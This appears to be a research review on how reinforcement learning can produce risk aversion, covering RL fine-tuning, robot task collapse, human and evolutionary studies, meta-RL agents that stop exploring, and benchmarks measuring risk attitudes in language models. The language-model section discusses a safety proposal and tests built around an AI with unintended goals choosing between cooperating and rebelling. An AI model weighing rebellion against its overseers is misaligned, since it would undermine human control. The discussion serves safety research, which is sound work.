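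Looser clipping did no better. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, so they stop raising the probability of a token in a successful answer once it has grown by a set proportion. With a limit of 28%, a token can go from 1% to only 1.28% in one round of updates. A higher limit gives rare successes more influence, but it cannot help when there are none. Qu and colleagues also found that a higher limit made entropy rise sharply. They attribute this to large steps toward unlikely tokens, which make the model less confident in its usual choices without teaching it the whole successful answer. Objectives that reward the best of several attempts also failed, because they only reweight successes the model has already produced.

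#### Easy problems can get in the way

In these experiments, adding easier problems mostly slowed learning on the hard ones, though it might also teach skills that help with them. Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, a tendency of on-policy learning to improve most where the agent already succeeds. In a simple policy with one correct and one wrong answer, the exact update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.21 when p is 30% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. When two such problems share weights, the easier one changes those weights far more.

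A model trained on a hard problem together with an unrelated easy one learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. A closely related easy problem helped slightly at first.

#### Guided exploration

POPE gives the model the beginning of a human solution and asks it to continue. For each hard problem, the researchers chose the shortest opening that let the starting model succeed at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training versions of these problems included an opening. The model was trained only on the text it wrote itself.

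The table gives pass@1 and pass@16, in percent, on 256 hard training problems attempted without any help. Before training, the scores were 0.6 and 7.4, so the starting model could solve some of these problems.

| Training problems | Ordinary training | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 14.3 / 38.9 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 14.0 / 36.4 |

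Guidance helped most when training included many easy problems, and it also helped on new problems. With about 1,000 easy problems in the training mixture, guidance raised pass@16 on the 2025 HMMT competition from 60.1% to 70.4% but made almost no difference on the easier AIME.

The model could still use what it had learned after the help was removed, possibly because its guided answers often went back over earlier steps. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or refer to the opening it was given, it did better on the guided problems but worse on the unguided ones. Training directly on full human solutions left pass@1 on the hard problems at only 2.0%. POPE therefore depends on outside information and the model's own practice, and it can't be used where no solution is available.

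### Robot policies that lose whole tasks

A robot policy can provide clearer evidence of abandonment, because researchers can start with tasks it already performs and check each one during training. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) takes this approach with SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. SmolVLA had learned seven simulated tasks from demonstrations and succeeded in about 65% of attempts overall. It was then trained with PPO on all seven at once for 200 rounds.

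A task counted as collapsed if its success rate, averaged over the last five evaluations, fell below half its starting level. This average covered 150 attempts per task, so one unlucky evaluation had little influence. The three groups of runs were meant to differ only in the method for setting the amount of random noise added to the robot's movements.

| Exploration noise | Collapsed tasks in each of three runs | Final success rates |
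|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4, 1, 0 | 32%, 47%, 51% |
| Learned by a network | 4, 6, 5 | 32%, 17%, 26% |
| Adjusted by a controller | 0, 0, 0 | 59%, 56%, 59% |

The controller adds more noise when a situation is unfamiliar or the estimated chance of success is low or uncertain, and less when the situation is familiar and going well. On average it used nearly as much noise as the fixed setting, but it gave more to tasks with lower starting success. Lowering the fixed level from 0.25 to 0.15 was not a reliable substitute, since one run kept all seven tasks but another lost two.

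An average score could hide these losses. In one run with fixed noise, six tasks collapsed for at least two evaluations in a row while the seventh improved on its starting level. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu note that this is consistent with interference between tasks, but they did not measure whether the tasks' updates conflicted. They also point out that a task whose success rate reaches zero may never produce another reward to learn from. Some tasks in the fixed-noise runs crossed the collapse threshold and later recovered, so a single low score doesn't prove a lasting loss.

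Three runs per group are too few for a firm conclusion about the controller. Two collapsed runs out of three against none out of three gives a p-value of 0.40, and even three against none would give 0.10. None of the methods improved on the policy's starting success rate. In separate tests on other robot tasks, the controller had no clear advantage over fixed noise and did worse on two of the tasks.

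## Tests of whether an agent has learned a risk attitude

An agent can abandon a strategy with variable rewards without having learned to avoid variance. To identify a learned risk attitude, researchers have to test how the trained policy responds to variance in general.

### Three tests

The most direct test is to freeze the policy's weights, so that it stops learning, and offer it new gambles with known odds and equal means. If the policy has learned to avoid variance, it will prefer gambles with a smaller spread, even among gambles unlike any in its training. If it has only underestimated one option, it should show no consistent preference, because the known odds replace the mistaken estimate.

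Describing a gamble to an agent tests its risk attitude only if its policy can interpret the odds. A network that steers an agent through a maze has no input for "a 15% chance of 100 coins". Researchers would first have to train it on tasks that display the odds, and that training could create the risk attitude they wanted to test for.

Researchers can also show the learner the rewards of options it did not choose. In the worked case from the theory section, a safe option always paid 1, a risky one paid 4 with probability 0.4, and the learner moved its estimate halfway to each new reward. Without exploration, it always settled permanently on the safe option. If it also sees the risky option's reward in every round, its estimate for that option is below 1 only when the last two rewards were both zero, which happens 36% of the time. It therefore chooses the risky option in 64% of rounds. If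 it instead averaged all past rewards equally, it would eventually choose the risky option almost every time. A learned aversion to variance should persist despite the extra information, at least at first, because it does not depend on a mistaken estimate.

The remaining test is to change the learning rate or the amount of exploration and see whether the avoidance changes. Emergent risk aversion should depend on both. In the worked case, raising the exploration rate from 1% to 10% made the learner choose the better option about nine times as often. A learned attitude should depend much less on these settings, provided the agent still learns it when trained under the new ones.

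However, a change in avoidance does not prove that variance was the cause. More exploration would also help the policy-gradient agent that stopped choosing the gold button, even though gold's reward never varied. A model that is aware of its training might also change its exploration deliberately.

### Feedback and experience in people

Denrell describes the experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals as good, and notes that Fetchenhauer and Dunning use it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People usually find out whether a stranger deserves trust only if they trust that stranger, so overly low opinions of strangers last longer than overly high ones.

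People take more risks when they can see the outcome of the option they didn't choose, as the hot stove effect predicts. But seeing a large missed win could also cause regret and make the risky option more tempting, even to someone who had already estimated its average outcome correctly. Greater risk-taking with this feedback is therefore evidence for the hot stove effect, but it does not rule out a change in preference.

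Field data raise the same difficulty. In *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) tracked the careers of more than 9,000 managers. Firms whose chief executives had experienced financial distress had less debt, saved more cash and invested less than other firms. To separate the executive's influence from the firm's circumstances, the researchers used changes of chief executive that had outside causes, and experience that managers had gained at other firms or in other jobs. The effects were stronger when the distress was recent or came at an important point in the manager's career, and in poorly governed firms.

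Denrell cites this study as evidence that the hot stove effect can explain executives' risk-taking. The stronger influence of recent experience fits a learner that gives recent outcomes more weight, but distress could also have made executives dislike risk, even when they judged the odds correctly. Executives can also watch other firms borrow and invest, so they get more information about the options they avoid than a bandit learner does. Offering the same executives gambles with known odds would help distinguish a pessimistic belief about debt from a general dislike of risk.

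### Weighting good and bad surprises unequally

A learner can avoid variance even if it sees every reward and never stops exploring. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that apply a utility function u to the prediction error, which is the difference between an outcome and the current estimate. For a single choice, the update becomes

Q ← Q + α u(R − Q)

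In a simple version proposed by Mihatsch and Neuneier, u multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.5, a bad surprise moves the estimate three times as far as a good one of the same size. The estimate then settles where the upward and downward movements balance. For the risky option in the worked case, this means

0.4 × 0.5 × (4 − Q) = 0.6 × 1.5 × Q

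which gives a Q of about 0.73. The option's mean is still 1.6, but the learner rates it below the safe reward of 1. The same happens for any κ above one third, and a negative κ makes the learner overrate the option instead.

Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to these risk-sensitive values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rate shrinks suitably. More exploration therefore makes the avoidance more dependable. Continued avoidance after a change in feedback or exploration could come from the learning rule, even if the policy has no general risk attitude. A table of estimates records a low value for one option but can't be used to judge a new gamble. A network trained with such a rule on many gambles with displayed odds, however, could learn a preference that carries over to new ones.

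#### An investment game

Shen and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the rule to the choices of 30 healthy young adults, who played 80 rounds of an investment game. Three times per round, participants invested between 0 and 3 euros in a stock, and the amount also determined which of two situations came next. Always investing 2 or 3 euros led to the best path, with an average total of 90 (standard deviation 14.9). Always investing 0 or 1 euro led to an average loss of 9.75 (standard deviation 6.9).

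In the later part of the game, 17 people mostly followed the best path, six mostly followed the worst, and seven had no clear preference. The researchers compared three models using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Applying the utility function to the prediction error lowered the score by 500 compared with standard Q-learning, while applying the function to the reward lowered the score by only 23.

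For most participants, the fitted utility curve flattened for larger surprises, both good and bad. Shen and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion for good surprises and risk-seeking for bad ones, in line with prospect theory's account of how people treat gains and losses. But the curve could also reflect a cautious way of learning that limits how much any single extreme outcome changes an estimate.

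The participants saw the best reward they could have had from each decision, but only for the situation they were in. Someone who always invested little never saw how prices moved in the situations that larger investments led to, so a lack of feedback could still explain the poor choices. An aversion to variance would also have to be extreme to explain the worst path on its own, because a person who knew the odds would be giving up about 100 on average to reduce the standard deviation by 8. The improved fit is good evidence that people did not learn as standard Q-learning would, but weaker evidence that they disliked variance.

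### Learning rules shaped by evolution

A good learning rule can also produce risk aversion in a population that has never faced risk. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues simulated bumblebees that searched flowers for nectar. Each bee had a simple neural network, and an evolutionary algorithm selected the network's learning rules. The evolved bees adapted quickly when the rewards changed but also avoided risk, as real bees do in experiments.

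Niv and colleagues found this risk aversion even in bees that had evolved without any risk. Selection could not have favoured a dislike of variance in those bees, so the aversion must have been a side effect of how they learned. A likely reason is that a learning rule must weight recent rewards heavily to track changes quickly.

*The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* makes a similar argument about foraging. In that study, simple rules that achieve a high long-run intake still appear sensitive to variance in a standard risk experiment. An animal's choices in the laboratory may therefore reflect a rule that works well in its natural environment rather than a separate preference about variance.

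Evolution does not always favour risk-averse learning. In *On Reinforcement Learning, Nurturing, and the Evolution of Risk Neutrality*, Robb and Hougen let only the learning rate evolve. One option always paid 100, and another paid 220 or nothing with equal chance. They expected that a period of free exploration, during which rewards did not affect an agent's chance of reproducing, would help the population learn to take the gamble, which paid more on average.

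In the longer runs with two options, the opposite happened. Populations without free exploration mostly evolved learning rates around 0.2, while those with it evolved rates around 0.8. At the higher rate, agents give most weight to recent rewards and tend to settle on the safe option. Robb and Hougen suggest that, without free exploration, agents that got lucky with the gamble left more descendants. When they added a third option, a gamble worse than the safe reward, the results came closer to their prediction. Having no free exploration led to risk aversion and a short period of it led to risk neutrality, but a long period gave nearly random results. The outcome therefore depends on how the environment and selection are set up.

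### Agents that learn not to explore

Training across many tasks can make an agent averse to exploring, even in new tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent plays several episodes of an unfamiliar task and remembers the earlier ones. Training over many such tasks adjusts the agent's weights so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. After training, the weights are frozen and the agent adapts using only its memory.

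Norman and Clune (2024) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit* how training for total reward can stop an agent from learning to explore. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls on a set of levers. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The others average zero, but the best of them gives 1.5. An agent that spends ten pulls finding the best lever and then always uses it earns about 135, compared with 50 from the guaranteed lever. But early in training, the agent cannot yet make good use of what it finds. If it uses the best lever in only 20% of the remaining pulls and otherwise chooses at random, it earns about 27. Because this is less than 50, training teaches the agent to stop exploring, so it never learns to use what exploration would reveal.

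Norman and Clune tested this on three kinds of task. They compared First-Explore, their own method, with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, which each train one policy to maximise total reward. They trained each method five times. The table gives the mean total reward, with a dash where they did not report a score.

| Method | Levers | Treasure rooms | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
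| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the lever task, four of the five RL² agents learned to pull only the lever with the guaranteed payoff and earned exactly 50. Two standard bandit algorithms, which explore by design, earned 117 and 123.

In the treasure rooms, an agent moved around a grid without seeing the rewards on it. Each reward was between −4 and 2, and the agent lost 1 on average when it found a new one. Only a third of the rewards were positive, with an average of 1, so returning to those recovered about a third of that loss in each later episode. Exploration therefore increased total reward only if the agent reliably returned to them in more than three later episodes. RL² and VariBAD agents learned to hardly move.

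The mazes had the same structure. Each reward location gave +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent had four episodes. The first try gave −0.4 on average, but the agent could return to a good location for +1 in each of the three remaining episodes, which brought the average total to 0.5. Trying a second location after a bad first one raised the best possible average to 0.64. All the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin in place and scored zero.

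First-Explore avoids this problem by training two policies. One learns to maximize reward in a single episode, and the other is rewarded when its discoveries improve the first policy's next episode. The exploring policy can therefore give up reward in its own episode, but Norman and Clune warn that it may also ignore penalties meant to prevent dangerous actions. After training, the method chooses how many episodes to explore before switching to the first policy.

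Refusing to explore looks like a learned dislike of risk, and it persists in new tasks after the weights are frozen. But when Norman and Clune lowered the guaranteed lever's reward from 0.5 to zero, RL² learned to explore and did well, although the other levers were as uncertain as before. Uncertainty alone was therefore not enough to stop exploration, and the reward given up by exploring also mattered. However, they trained separate agents for the two versions. A stricter test would take the agents that had learned to pull only the guaranteed lever and give them a new set of levers in which that lever gives no reward.

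These agents are a borderline case of abandonment. Early in training they acted almost at random and must sometimes have found high-paying levers, but they had not yet learned to go back to them reliably.

### Measuring risk aversion in language models

Language models can read stated odds, so researchers can test their attitude to gambles directly. Much of the recent interest comes from a safety proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues that developers should train AI systems to be averse to risk in money and other resources. A system with unintended goals might then accept a likely, modest payment for cooperating rather than risk a rebellion that could bring it far more.

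The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent values a gamble X at its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it considers equally good:

CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

This is the exponential objective from the maze with β = −α, but here it describes the choices of a trained policy. With α = 0.01 per dollar, four gambles with the same mean have very different certainty equivalents:

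| Gamble with a mean of $50 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| $50 for sure | $50 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $38 |
| 10% chance of $500 | $10 |
| 1% chance of $5,000 | $1 |

An experimenter can offer a model with frozen weights a choice between each gamble and various sure amounts, and find the amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure amount. If every gamble has an expected value of $50, a risk-neutral model would switch at $50 every time.

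#### From low stakes to high stakes

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, investigated whether a risk attitude learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on much larger prizes, with results spanning 98 orders of magnitude. Each test question offered a choice between a "cooperate" option with a likely, moderate gain and a "rebel" option with a less likely but much larger one.

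Before training, the model cooperated on about 2% of the highest-stakes questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce risk-averse answers, raised this to about 70%. Adding questions with equally good options gave the same result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it answers, reached 39%. The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families.

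The model's choices changed even at stakes far outside those used in training, which is good evidence that it learned more than a few particular answers. But even the best versions chose the risky option about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attitude is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. The choices were also hypothetical, and the training did not use reinforcement learning with variable rewards. The experiment therefore shows how to measure a learned attitude, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning produces one.

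Some questions also allow a simpler explanation. One item from the benchmark has these two options:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The two options have means of about $14,000 and $679,000. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 chooses the first only because that option has a lower chance of loss. The agent considers both options almost as bad as a certain loss of $70,000, and their certainty equivalents are only about $45 apart. A model that always picked the option with the smaller chance of loss would make the same choice without having learned anything about the target degree of risk aversion.

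#### Testing for too much caution

A test can distinguish moderate risk aversion from a simple preference for safety only if it includes questions where a moderately risk-averse agent should choose the riskier option. Forethought gives the example of a 99% chance of $10 against a 51% chance of $394. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values these at about $10 and $69, so it should choose the second. An overly cautious model would choose the first.

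*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) included such questions and also varied the format. Some versions embedded the decision in a larger task, required the model to act through a software tool, or replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely". Others let the model divide a budget freely, or offered gambles close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent.

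The training method started from a written description of a risk-averse character. One copy of the model, with the description in its prompt, was the teacher. A second copy answered open-ended decision problems without the description, and training moved its word choices closer to the teacher's. The training problems excluded two-option menus with numerical odds, so the main benchmark's format was new to the model.

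The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over four groups of questions in changed formats. Qwen versions trained on the original benchmark's format scored between 46% and 57%. Choosing the best of 12 character descriptions probably raised the character-trained scores somewhat, but that alone can't explain so large a difference. On the two Gemma models, the versions trained on the benchmark did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

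The changed formats also revealed failures that could go unnoticed with the original questions. When the researchers removed the list of options, models trained on the benchmark often put the whole budget into the gamble. The character-trained version of the largest Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. Character training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards. Impatience could therefore look like risk aversion in a test that pays a safe reward sooner than a risky one.

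#### What a choice can show

The prompt still influences a model whose weights are frozen. In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, models readily followed a character description in the prompt, but the Qwen models learned it much less well through training. An attitude that comes from the prompt may disappear when the description is removed. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that even with help from the prompt, models mostly failed to keep a target attitude on new problems, while further training produced a more lasting shift. It also found DPO more effective than supervised fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, so the best method seems to depend on the target and the test.

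Similar choices can also come from different processes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, used the St. Petersburg game, a coin-flipping gamble that people will pay only a small amount to play even though its expected payout is infinite. They found that language models can make decisions similar to people's without using the same reasoning. A model might, for example, repeat a memorised answer to a famous puzzle. Gambles with unfamiliar numbers and formats reduce this problem, because a memorised answer is less likely to fit them.

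Researchers could study why a model abandoned a strategy with variable rewards by giving the same gambles to copies of the model saved before and after the change. If its certainty equivalents fell across many unrelated gambles, training changed its general attitude to risk. If they stayed the same, the model more likely came to estimate a lower reward for that strategy or lost the ability to carry it out.
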